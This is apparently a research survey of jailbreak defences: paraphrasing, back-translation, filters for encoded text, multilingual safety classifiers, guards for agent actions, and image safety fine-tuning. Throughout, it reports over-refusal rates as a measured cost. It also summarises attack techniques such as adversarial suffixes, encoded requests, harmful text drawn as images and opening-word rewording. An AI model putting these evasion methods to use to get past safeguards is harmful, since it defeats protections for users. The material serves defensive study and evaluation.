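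These figures are worse than what most users would experience. The harmless prompts came from a test of requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, and the average success rate of a single disguise was only about a quarter of the combined rate. The full method made 2.2 times as many calls to the main model as using a classifier alone, and took 1.9 times as long.

### Paraphrasing and back-translation

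Paraphrasing rewrites a prompt to try to remove its disguise. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT paraphrase harmful requests that ended in computer-generated gibberish designed to prevent refusals. Attack success against Vicuna, an open model, fell from 79% to 5%, the same as without the gibberish. Against Alpaca, which answered 95% of the undisguised requests, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because paraphrasing can expose a harmful request but the model still has to refuse it. Paraphrasing also reduced the quality of answers to harmless prompts by 10% to 15%.

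*SoK* (2026) found the same trade-off when it tested nine kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. With paraphrasing, average attack success was 0.67%, but over-refusal on harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 33.2%. SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers, left attack success at 20% and over-refusal at 10%. When Zhang and colleagues combined their restatement method with a defence that paraphrases and votes, attack success fell to 30%, the lowest they measured, but over-refusal was 84%.

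Back-translation can mean translating a prompt into another language and back, which is another way to paraphrase it. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) use the term for inferring a prompt from the model's answer. The main model first answers the original prompt. A second model then infers what request would produce that answer, and the main model receives the inferred request. If the main model refuses it, the system withholds the original answer.

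Guessing the request from the model's answer doesn't require anyone to recognize the disguise. On one set of persuasive jailbreaks, this method cut the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 from 92% to 30%, while paraphrasing cut it to 62%. When the attack could adapt to the defence, the method cut the rate against Vicuna from 92% to 44%, while the rate with paraphrasing was 96%. The test was small, with 50 requests in most comparisons, and lenient, because an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum harm score. To limit over-refusal, Wang and colleagues ignore a guess if the original answer would be an unlikely response to it.

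### Flagging statistically unusual text

A filter can also flag text that looks abnormal without working out what it means. The older approach uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σᵢ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens)

Gibberish has high perplexity because each token is hard to predict. Jain and colleagues caught nearly all their gibberish attacks by flagging high-perplexity prompts, but the version of their filter that checked short stretches of text also flagged about 9% of harmless prompts. They suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences rather than discarding them.

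*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses a measure that takes less compute, the average number of characters per token. Common English words are often single tokens, but encoded text breaks into many short ones. In the paper's example, 613 characters of English took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Encoded with a simple letter-substitution code, the same passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the best threshold was 2.92 characters per token.

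When five encodings were applied to about 20,000 English prompts, the method was at least 99.1% accurate on each encoding with all four tokenizers tested. It separated encoded from ordinary text more clearly than perplexity did and worked on passages as short as about three tokens, so a filter can also scan a long message piece by piece.

Accuracy dropped sharply on Chinese and Arabic, which also use few characters per token. To fix this, Zychlinski and Kainan first run the text through GPT-2's older tokenizer, which breaks Chinese and Arabic characters into fragments. This identifies the script, so the filter can apply the threshold only to text in Latin letters and digits. They did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic, which would still get through.

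Even a very accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when encoded text is rare. If 100 of 100,000 messages were encoded and the filter flagged 0.5% of the rest, it would flag about 500 ordinary messages and at most 100 encoded ones. Many of the encoded messages would be harmless too, so it is better to try decoding a flagged message than to block it.

### Training the classifier on transformed examples

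A classifier can also learn to read disguised text directly. The training data then needs harmless encoded examples, or the classifier may learn to treat encoding itself as dangerous. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a classifier for AI agents, pairs harmful and harmless encoded examples in its risk categories. In one pair, the harmful request hides part of a hacking term in percent codes, while the harmless one asks why web addresses write a space as %20.

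Training on one kind of harmful prompt may not protect against another. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful prompts written by people, and gibberish attacks still succeeded against it at least 95% of the time.

Normalization can also undo the benefit of training on disguised text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that normalizing the training data removed the disguised examples the detector needed to learn from. The detector worked better when it was trained on the raw text and normalization was applied only to its inputs after training.

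## How well do multilingual safety classifiers work?

A safety classifier that reads many languages can check a message without translating it into English first. The best open classifiers now do almost as well on translated English test prompts as on the originals. They are less reliable on culturally specific content and in low-resource languages. One recent classifier with a good average score wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless prompts in two groups of Asian languages.

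### The two main designs

One design adds a classification head to a small encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The head is a thin layer that converts those numbers into a probability that the text is unsafe. *CREST* uses XLM-R, an encoder trained on text in 100 languages. XLM-R tends to give similar numbers to texts in related languages, so a head trained on Hindi examples can also work in Marathi.

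The other design is a language model fine-tuned to write its verdict as text, for example "unsafe" followed by the type of harm. PolyGuard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Ant Group's SingGuard work this way. Some of these classifiers can also read a developer's rules in the prompt and name the rule a message breaks.

In both designs, the classifier learns to read a language during pretraining and learns what to flag from labelled safety examples. Most of the non-English examples are translations. For instance, *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) trained the multilingual versions of its encoder classifiers on examples that DeepSeek-V3.1 had translated into 23 languages.

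Encoders are much faster. Stepanov and Smechov report typical times below 30 milliseconds for a text of 1,024 tokens, and below 10 milliseconds for their smallest model. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.43 seconds for a direct verdict and 7.28 seconds when the model first reasons through the rules one by one. The two teams used different set-ups, so the comparison is only rough.

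SingGuard can save time by reasoning only when it is unsure. It writes a first verdict and compares the probabilities of the two possible words. If the first verdict is "unsafe", then

confidence = *P*(unsafe) / (*P*(safe) + *P*(unsafe))

SingGuard stops if its confidence in its initial verdict reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, it goes through the rules and may change the verdict. The process takes 0.67 seconds on average, with almost no loss of accuracy.

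Most studies score classifiers by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. One that catches half of the unsafe items, with 95% of its flags correct, scores 0.66.

### Which languages to train on

PolyGuard's developers trained it on every language they wanted it to cover. Its training set has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, according to *CREST*. The languages include Hindi, Thai and Arabic, but none from sub-Saharan Africa. Some examples come from real conversations with chatbots, and others are human-checked translations of the English WildGuardMix data. The project also produced PolyGuardPrompts, a test of about 29,000 prompts with answers, which other developers now use to compare classifiers.

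CREST's developers tried to cover 100 languages by training on 13. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100, averaged the XLM-R embeddings of the translations for each language, and clustered the languages into eight groups based on those averages. They then picked one or two languages from each group, such as Hindi, Russian, Arabic and Finnish, and trained on about 30,000 English safety examples translated into each. They call all 13 high-resource, although the list includes Swahili, which most other studies class as low-resource.

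On six tests, the larger version of CREST, with about half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 0.86 in English. In 11 low-resource languages it wasn't trained on, its averages ranged from 0.83 in Icelandic to 0.86 in Javanese. In French, Italian and Portuguese, it roughly matched a PolyGuard model of similar size, though only PolyGuard was trained on those languages.

Training directly on the target language might not have added much. A version of CREST trained only on Hindi scored 0.839 in Assamese, compared with 0.847 for a version trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi version scored slightly higher than the version trained on Sindhi, 0.861 to 0.856.

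The evidence that the clusters matter is weaker. On a group of Indic languages, a version of CREST trained on Hindi scored 0.863 and one trained on Chinese scored 0.827. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese version scored only slightly higher than the Hindi one, at 0.858 to 0.851. Training on both Hindi and Chinese gave the best result in each group, at about 0.87 to 0.88, so some of CREST's success may come from variety alone. A comparison with 13 randomly chosen languages would show how much the clustering adds.

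CREST's scores also come from easy conditions. The non-English tests were all machine translations, like its training data. Three of the six tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected test of culturally specific harms, the larger version of CREST scored 0.57 and the smaller one 0.69, while PolyGuard's larger model scored 0.76. CREST did better on IndicSafe, scoring 0.82 on its native examples from India.

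*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, describes two language-model classifiers trained on English and 46 other languages. For an early version, the team translated only the harmful prompts, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. To prevent this, the team now translates each harmful prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic.

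They also kept some of the data in each language out of training, from 10% in high-resource languages to 70% in the lowest-resource ones. This allows better measurement in languages with little safety data, but leaves less training data for the languages that need it most.

Checking translations was also harder in low-resource languages. The team used a language model to check whether each harmful prompt kept its intent in translation. In a trial on Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, found accurate. The team turned the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so translations that weaken a prompt's harmful intent are more likely to reach the training data in those languages.

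On PolyGuardPrompts, the four-billion-parameter HaloGuard scored 0.88 and the 0.8-billion-parameter one 0.86, compared with 0.87 for PolyGuard's seven-billion-parameter model. The table breaks down the larger HaloGuard's results by language group.

| Language group | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.1% | 99.7% | 0.90 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 12.7% | 98.7% | 0.92 |
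| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 17.6% | 98.1% | 0.89 |
| Arabic-script languages | 17.8% | 97.4% | 0.88 |
| Indic languages | 60.7% | 90.7% | 0.67 |
| Southeast Asian languages | 52.6% | 88.0% | 0.68 |

The Indic row probably describes only Hindi, and the Southeast Asian row only Thai. *HaloGuard 1.0* presents this breakdown as a separate internal test, but weighting each group's figures by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts gives the paper's overall averages. PolyGuardPrompts has one Indic language and one Southeast Asian language. If the breakdown comes from that test, that would also explain why it has no row for African languages, even though HaloGuard was trained on seven.

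The HaloGuard paper attributes the false alarms in these two groups partly to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data. Its figures don't support this, because the share was even lower in the European data (26.7%) and in the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data (25.4%), where the classifier did well. More capacity didn't solve the problem either, since the smaller HaloGuard flagged 68.5% and 62.7% of harmless prompts in the same two groups.

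### What local data adds

Local examples matter most where everyday speech differs from the language of public datasets. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for Singapore, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The Singapore government now uses it. The researchers trained only a small head on top of embeddings, the lists of numbers an encoder produces, from an OpenAI model. Training takes about a minute on an ordinary processor.

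Tan and colleagues' training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums. They labelled the texts with three language models, chosen from six because they agreed best with six human annotators.

Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.45 for public English datasets alone. Using both raised the score only to 0.82. The amount of data may partly explain the gap between the first two scores, because the final training set had more than five times as many local comments as public English texts.

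When building LionGuard 2, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate local comments into Malay and Tamil, but dropped the translations because they lowered the classifier's F1. They suspect the translations lost some of the toxicity or missed the context. The final training set contains almost no text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Even so, LionGuard 2 scored between 0.78 and 0.88 in Chinese and Malay on RabakBench, a Singaporean safety test, and 0.67 in Tamil. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.66 to 0.70 in Chinese and Malay and 0.07 in Tamil.

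The choice of encoder limits what a classifier head can learn. When Tan and colleagues replaced OpenAI's embeddings with recent ones from Cohere, the Tamil score fell from 0.67 to 0.04. Developers who use another company's embeddings must also retrain and retest their classifier whenever that company changes them.

LionGuard 2 had an advantage on RabakBench, which uses the same harm categories and shares an author with it. On OpenAI's general English moderation test, it scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for Llama Guard 3. When fine-tuned on the local data, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.90 on Singlish, compared with 0.86 for the small head, but the fine-tuning took 16 hours on a specialist processor.

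Nvidia's CultureGuard tries to generate local content instead of collecting it. A language model adapts English safety examples to another culture, and a machine translation system then translates them into that culture's language. This could add the local names and situations that translation alone lacks. Tan and colleagues' experience suggests that slurs and slang may still be a problem, because the method relies on machine translation for them.

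### African languages

In African languages, many specialist classifiers do little better than guessing. AfriGuard, a test that Azime and colleagues built in ten African languages, has two safe and two unsafe prompts about each local situation, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognizing a sensitive topic. Three native speakers labelled each prompt. Nearly half of the specialist classifiers had an F1 of 0.53 or lower in these languages. This version of F1 averages the scores for safe and unsafe prompts, so random guessing would get about 0.5.

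General-purpose language models did better than the specialist classifiers. Larger models were not always better, as the nine-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma beat the 27-billion one. Models that were better at spotting unsafe prompts often had larger gaps in performance between English and the African languages. A high English score is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will do in Igbo or Wolof.

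Training on African data helped small classifiers perform about as well as models up to 30 times their size. Azime and colleagues trained the classifiers on AfriGuard and a larger synthetic extension, but both the training and the test data began as English text written by xAI's Grok 3. Prompts written from scratch by Hausa or Oromo speakers would be a harder test.

### How one classifier can score 0.84 and 0.52

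F1 scores can vary more between tests than between classifiers. Bai and colleagues ran the same classifiers on PolyGuardPrompts and on RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages. Qwen3Guard-8B in its "loose" setting had an F1 of 0.84 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.52 on RTP-LX.

That fall may have little to do with language. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and its loose setting treats controversial text as safe. In the strict setting, which treats controversial text as unsafe, the same model scored 0.88 and 0.86.

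Bai and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, and the false-positive rate follows from these. If *u* is the share of items that are unsafe, then

*u* = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

false-positive rate = recall × (1 / precision − 1) × *u* / (1 − *u*)

This gives a *u* of about 43% for PolyGuardPrompts and 75% for RTP-LX. The table adds the calculated false-positive rates and, for comparison, an imaginary classifier that flags everything.

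| Classifier | Test | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | PolyGuardPrompts | 87.7% | 75.1% | 2.7% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | RTP-LX | 50.7% | 35.4% | 2.6% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | PolyGuardPrompts | 89.6% | 87.1% | 8.5% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | RTP-LX | 80.2% | 83.2% | 28.8% | 0.86 |
| Flags everything | PolyGuardPrompts | 43% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
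| Flags everything | RTP-LX | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0.86 |

Qwen3Guard evidently classed almost half of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX as controversial. Developers disagree about whether a safety classifier should flag an insult, since an insult isn't a request for harmful help. HaloGuard's evaluation excludes RTP-LX for this reason, and the classifier is designed to give crude insults scores near zero.

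A high F1 score in the table can be uninformative. The strict setting scores 0.86 on RTP-LX, but a classifier that flagged every prompt would do at least as well, because three-quarters of the prompts in that test are unsafe.

Comparing F1 scores on WildGuardMix and PolyGuardPrompts gives a better measure of the language gap, because PolyGuardPrompts consists largely of translations of WildGuardMix. These scores come from Bai and colleagues' tests.

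| Classifier | WildGuardMix, English | PolyGuardPrompts, 17 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SingGuard-8B | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| WildGuard | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The two strongest multilingual classifiers scored about 0.01 lower on the multilingual test than on the English one, while WildGuard, which was trained on English data, scored 0.12 lower. SingGuard's two-billion-parameter version matched the eight-billion one in English but fell behind it on the multilingual test. The two tests are only roughly comparable, because PolyGuardPrompts, the multilingual one, also includes English and some real multilingual conversations.

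When most items are safe, a classifier can be highly accurate and still miss many of the harmful ones. On the chatbot answers in PolyGuardPrompts, Llama Guard 3 was 92.1% accurate but caught only 57.5% of the harmful answers. An estimated 177 of every 1,000 answers were harmful. Llama Guard 3 caught 102 of these and missed 75, and it wrongly flagged 4 of the 823 safe answers. A classifier that labelled every answer safe would have been 82% accurate.

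When a test has too few safe items, a high F1 score can hide false positives. About 95% of the answers in RTP-LX count as harmful. IBM's Granite Guardian had the highest F1 there, 0.97, with a recall of 99.99%, but judging by these figures, it probably also flagged practically every safe answer. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately for each language would show both how much harmful content a classifier misses and how often it flags safe content.

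Faulty test labels also make classifier scores less certain. The HaloGuard team reviewed 1,420 of its classifier's apparent errors on English tests and attributed 51.5% of them to faulty labels, including one that marked "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. The team judged these cases by its own rules, so the true share of faulty labels may be lower. Even so, two developers with different rules would get different scores from the same classifier.

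OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open models that classify text by a policy the developer writes. OpenAI's report on them gives multilingual scores only for chat. Those scores measure how well the models answer in other languages, which may differ from how well they apply a policy to text in those languages.

### Classifiers that check an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out tasks using tools such as email or banking software. Before each step, a guard can read the user's request, the record of the agent's actions so far and its proposed next action, then allow or block that action. LinguaGuardBench (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, October 2026) translates only the user's request to test whether language alone changes the guard's decisions.

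The benchmark has 1,220 labelled steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. The steps stay identical while the request appears in German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also added meaningless spaces to the English instructions to see how often each guard's verdict changed when the meaning had not, and subtracted that rate from their measure of changed verdicts.

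The table shows some of the 19 guards. The changes are in percentage points compared with English.

| Guard | Harmless steps blocked, English | Change, Turkish | Change, Amharic | Recall, English | Change, Turkish | Change, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.2% | +0.5 | not tested | 98.8% | −0.4 | not tested |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 33.8% | +4.1 | +5.0 | 97.7% | +0.3 | +1.7 |
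| Gemma 4 12B | 30.3% | +2.0 | +2.8 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 17.2% | −0.6 | −1.4 | 54.0% | −4.3 | −7.4 |
| Safiron 8B | 18.3% | +0.2 | −0.6 | 41.2% | −3.4 | −3.1 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 7.1% | +2.8 | +1.8 | 89.2% | −3.1 | +0.3 |

Frontier models' error rates barely changed, while open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more safe steps. Nemotron 3.5 blocked about 43 more of the 868 safe steps in Amharic than in English. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had a statistically significant loss of recall. Nemotron Nano 9B missed about 26 more of the 352 unsafe steps in Amharic than in English, where it already missed almost half.

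Size may not cause this pattern. In English, the larger open guards blocked nearly all the unsafe steps and about a third of the safe ones, so they already tended to block borderline steps. The guards that lost the most recall were already poor at detecting unsafe steps in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call the link with size a tendency, and it has exceptions. TS-Guard has 7.6 billion parameters but blocked more safe steps in three languages, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 blocked slightly fewer in four.

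A guard's verdicts can change between languages without getting worse. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, the most of any guard. But it wrongly blocked 44% of safe steps in English, and that rate was 4 to 8 percentage points lower in every other language, with no significant loss of recall.

Gemini's verdicts didn't change with the language of the user's request because it judged each action from the agent's record alone. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. But a guard that works this way can't use the request to tell whether the user wanted an unusual action.

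The evidence on frontier models in low-resource languages is also limited, because Gemini was the only one tested in Swahili and Amharic, and it had produced the translations. The benchmark is less demanding than real use. It keeps emails and web pages in English, which isolates the effect of the request's language, but an Amharic speaker's agent would probably read those in Amharic too.

A few instructions account for much of the change. In one task, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps when the user asked in English for a highly rated hotel in Paris, and 92% when the user asked in Turkish. Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow because the 1,220 steps come from only 58 instructions. They suggest that developers first test translations of long, numbered lists of tasks, which several guards had trouble with.

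## Does safety training on images and speech bring them up to the standard of text?

Training on unsafe images can bring a model's refusals up to the standard of text on common tests, but a small change in wording can undo much of the gain. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on about 3,000 examples with images. The success rate of attacks that drew harmful requests as pictures fell from 90.4% to zero. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) reworded harmful questions to begin with a particular word. With up to three tries per question, the attack success rate against a model trained on the same data rose from 0.2% to 55%. Speech models refuse most plainly spoken harmful requests but fail far more often when someone alters the sound.

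### How a picture or a sound reaches the language model

A language model works on vectors, or lists of numbers, with one for each token of text. To make it accept images, developers usually add two parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors that describe its content, and a projection layer converts these into the kind of vector the language model already reads. If *V* is the encoder, *P* the projection layer and *L* the language model, then

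image vectors = *P*(*V*(image))

answer = *L*(text vectors, image vectors)

The language model processes both sets of vectors together and generates its answer one token at a time, as it would for text alone. Many speech models work the same way and use an encoder to turn short stretches of sound into vectors.

Developers typically start from a language model that already refuses harmful requests, then train it further on questions about images. This further training weakens refusals even when no image is present. Zong and colleagues sent the same text requests to several language models and to the image models built from them. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, Vicuna 7B answered 9.5% of the unsafe questions, while LLaVA-1.5 7B, which was built from Vicuna, answered 26.5%.

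A safety classifier found 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's training data. Removing them and retraining lowered the rate only to 22.5%, so ordinary image data seems to weaken refusals too. Part of the change was a general drop in refusals, even of harmless questions. LLaVA refused 8.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 26.0% for Vicuna.

Adding an image has a much larger effect. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave five models 1,110 harmful questions, each with a harmless picture that wasn't needed to answer it. Four of the five gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time. Without the pictures, all five gave harmless answers nearly 100% of the time, so they were still able to refuse. Gou and colleagues suspect that image vectors shift the language model's input away from the kind it learned to refuse on, which would be another case of mismatched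 generalization.

### Training on unsafe images

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a dataset with 2,000 training images, 977 of them harmful, such as hateful memes and deceptive adverts. For each harmful image, GPT-4 wrote a question and an answer explaining why the image is unsafe. For each harmless image, it wrote a safe question with a helpful answer and a harmful question with a refusal. Because both questions share an image, a model can't learn from the image alone which one to refuse.

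Zong and colleagues either mixed these examples into LLaVA's original image training, where they made up 0.3% of the data, or added a round of training afterwards. The extra round included 5,000 ordinary examples to keep the model helpful and took less than an hour on two A100 processors. After this round, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 0.9% of harmful questions about harmless images, down from 87.5%, and 0.2% of questions about harmful images, down from 72.6%. When the team left privacy examples out of the training data, the model still refused every harmful privacy image in the test.

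The ordinary examples were needed to limit refusals of harmless questions. With VLGuard alone, the model refused 58.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples lowered that to 19.2%, compared with 8.8% for the original LLaVA and 26.0% for Vicuna. Ordinary text examples worked about as well as ordinary image examples.

VLGuard's gains were smaller on questions from another dataset, SPA-VL. Chen and colleagues found that mixed training lowered the success rate of attacks on LLaVA there from 46.4% to 14.3%, while refusals of harmless questions rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. The same model refused only 4.5% of VLGuard's own harmless questions, so testing on VLGuard alone would have missed most of the over-refusal.

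Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SPA-VL*, used preference optimization and a far larger dataset of 100,788 examples. They collected images from the web, had Google's Gemini write three questions about each, and gathered answers from 12 models. GPT-4V then compared two answers to each question and chose the more harmless and helpful one.

Training LLaVA with DPO on about 30,000 of these examples cut its average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 20.5% to 0.6%. The benchmark presents harmful requests as text, generated pictures, pictures of words, and generated pictures with words attached. The rate was still 18.8% with 1,000 examples and 4.5% with 5,000. Using 90,000 brought no further gain.

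Variety in the training answers also mattered. When all the answers came from the three safest models, LLaVA complied with 65.4% of harmful text requests that told it to begin by agreeing, compared with 6.5% when the answers came from all 12 models. A model seems to need bad answers to learn what to avoid.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced Robust-VLGuard, a successor to VLGuard. The paper's method trains only the image encoder and adds random noise to about 70% of the training images, so that slightly corrupted pictures are less likely to get past the model's refusals. Training takes about three hours on one A100. The paper also found that VLGuard left LLaVA-1.5 as helpful as before, probably because the training mixture included some of LLaVA's original training data, but made InternVL2-8B overcautious and noticeably less helpful.

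### Can text-only training protect against images?

Since the language model reads every input as vectors, training it on text alone might be enough. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested this with a method called unlearning, which pushes a model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals. They left the image encoder and projection layer unchanged and trained the language model to minimize

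loss = −0.5 × *l*(harmful answer) + *l*(refusal) + *D*

Here *l* is the negative log-probability of an answer, so it is large when the answer is unlikely. The minus sign therefore makes harmful answers less likely. *D* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

This training contained no images, yet it cut the success rate of a set of image-and-text jailbreaks against LLaVA-1.5 from 37.5% to 1.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a varied collection of image jailbreaks lowered the rate to 6.8% and took 14.3 hours, versus 2.2 hours for the text method. Fine-tuning on FigStep, a narrow set of harmful requests drawn as pictures, left the rate at 38.2%. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a dataset's range of harms matters more than whether it includes images.

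The training made LLaVA's answers to ordinary text questions worse. A reward model's average score for these answers fell from 0.49 to 0.31, although LLaVA's accuracy on image questions stayed at about 68%. These tests wouldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Zong and colleagues got the opposite result with ordinary fine-tuning on a text-only safety dataset. LLaVA stopped complying with direct harmful requests in text, but the success rate of attacks that drew the request as a picture fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. For harmful questions about harmless images, the rate fell from 87.5% to 85.1%.

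The training method probably explains part of the conflict. When Chakraborty and colleagues tried both unlearning and fine-tuning on the same narrow image set, unlearning cut attack success to 21.0%, but fine-tuning didn't reduce it. The two teams also used different image tests, so a fair comparison would apply both methods to the same text and score them on the same images. Text data also can't teach a model what a hateful meme looks like. After text-only fine-tuning, LLaVA still answered 56.6% of questions about harmful images.

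### Describing the image in words

Gou and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their method, ECSO, turns a suspicious image into text so that the language model's existing refusals can work:

1. The model answers the question with the image as usual.
2. It then judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the image in words, with the user's question in view.
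4. It answers again from the description alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The method relies on models being better at recognizing harm than at avoiding it. When LLaVA-1.5 7B judged a sample of 1,000 of its own answers, half of them unsafe, it was correct more than 95% of the time.

On MM-SafetyBench requests posed as pictures with words attached, ECSO lowered LLaVA's rate of harmful answers from 51.2% to 13.6%. The paper's summary row implies a starting rate of 67.9%, but 51.2% is the average of its eight category figures and matches the improvement the paper reports. Gou and colleagues left out five other categories because language models handled them poorly even as text, so ECSO would have little safety to restore there.

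Removing the image may matter less than the name ECSO (Eyes Closed, Safety On) suggests. On the 1,110 questions with unneeded pictures, ECSO raised LLaVA's share of harmless answers from about 20% to 91.8%. The share was still 85.6% when the image was kept alongside the description, so most of the gain came from the second attempt and its safety instruction. Gou and colleagues report that removing the image made a larger difference on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture itself.

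A description can leave out what the user needs. In one example, a general caption omitted where two elephants were standing, and the model then answered a question about their positions incorrectly. A caption written with the question in mind included the positions. Between zero and 4.6% of ordinary image questions were wrongly flagged, depending on the model and test, and even then the user got an answer instead of a refusal. But every message needs at least two calls to the model, and a flagged one needs four.

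ECSO can also produce training data. Gou and colleagues replaced VLGuard's answers with ones generated by ECSO, and LLaVA fine-tuned on these was safer than LLaVA fine-tuned on the original answers.

The restatement tests in *Blind, Not Weak*, which included six image disguises, were harder than the tests Gou and colleagues used. The restatement results suggest that turning images into text isn't enough against someone who can try several disguises.

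The next table compares text and image results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Repair | Text test | Before | After | Image test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, extra round | Direct requests (AdvBench) | 6.5 | 0.0 | Requests drawn as pictures (FigStep) | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| SPA-VL with DPO | MM-SafetyBench as text | 34.5 | 0.0 | MM-SafetyBench as pictures with words | 17.3 | 1.2 |
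| Text-only unlearning | PKU-SafeRLHF | 16.2 | 6.0 | Image-and-text jailbreaks (JailBreakV) | 37.5 | 1.8 |
| ECSO | MM-SafetyBench as text | 18.1 | not used | MM-SafetyBench as pictures with words | 51.2 | 13.6 |

After each repair, the image rate was close to or below the text rate. The rates before repair are less certain because the studies disagree about the same model. Zhang and colleagues found LLaVA weaker on text than on pictures with words, while Gou and colleagues found the reverse on the same benchmark. On AdvBench, Zong and colleagues measured attack success of 6.5%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 98.1%. Differences in the model's instructions, the choice of questions and how answers were judged could all contribute. Comparisons within one study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

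### Does fine-tuning teach surface cues?

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can pass these tests without learning to recognize harm. In VLGuard, more than 80% of the safe questions begin with "what", while "share" occurs only in unsafe ones. A model could learn to answer or refuse based on the opening word.

To test this, they reworded VLGuard's harmful questions to begin with "what" and its harmless ones to begin with "share". The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, in percent. The last two rows show results for versions of the unlearning remedy that Chen and colleagues propose.

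| Training | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, reworded | Harmless refused, original wording | Harmless refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLGuard, mixed in | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 |
| VLGuard, extra round | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

The reworded attack figures allow three tries per question, which inflates them. With one try, the rate for mixed training was 24.7%, still about a hundred times the rate with the original wording. A larger model didn't help. The rate for LLaVA-1.5 13B with mixed training was 0.5% before rewording and 57.0% after.

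Two further checks support the explanation. Paraphrases that didn't begin with "what" rarely worked, and hiding that word from the model made it much more likely to refuse. A different kind of attack, a computer-generated string of 20 tokens, raised attack success only to 5.5%, so the training had left a specific weakness.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to unlearn harmful content without teaching refusals. RMU, one of their two methods, minimizes

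‖*M*(*x*) − *c***v**‖²

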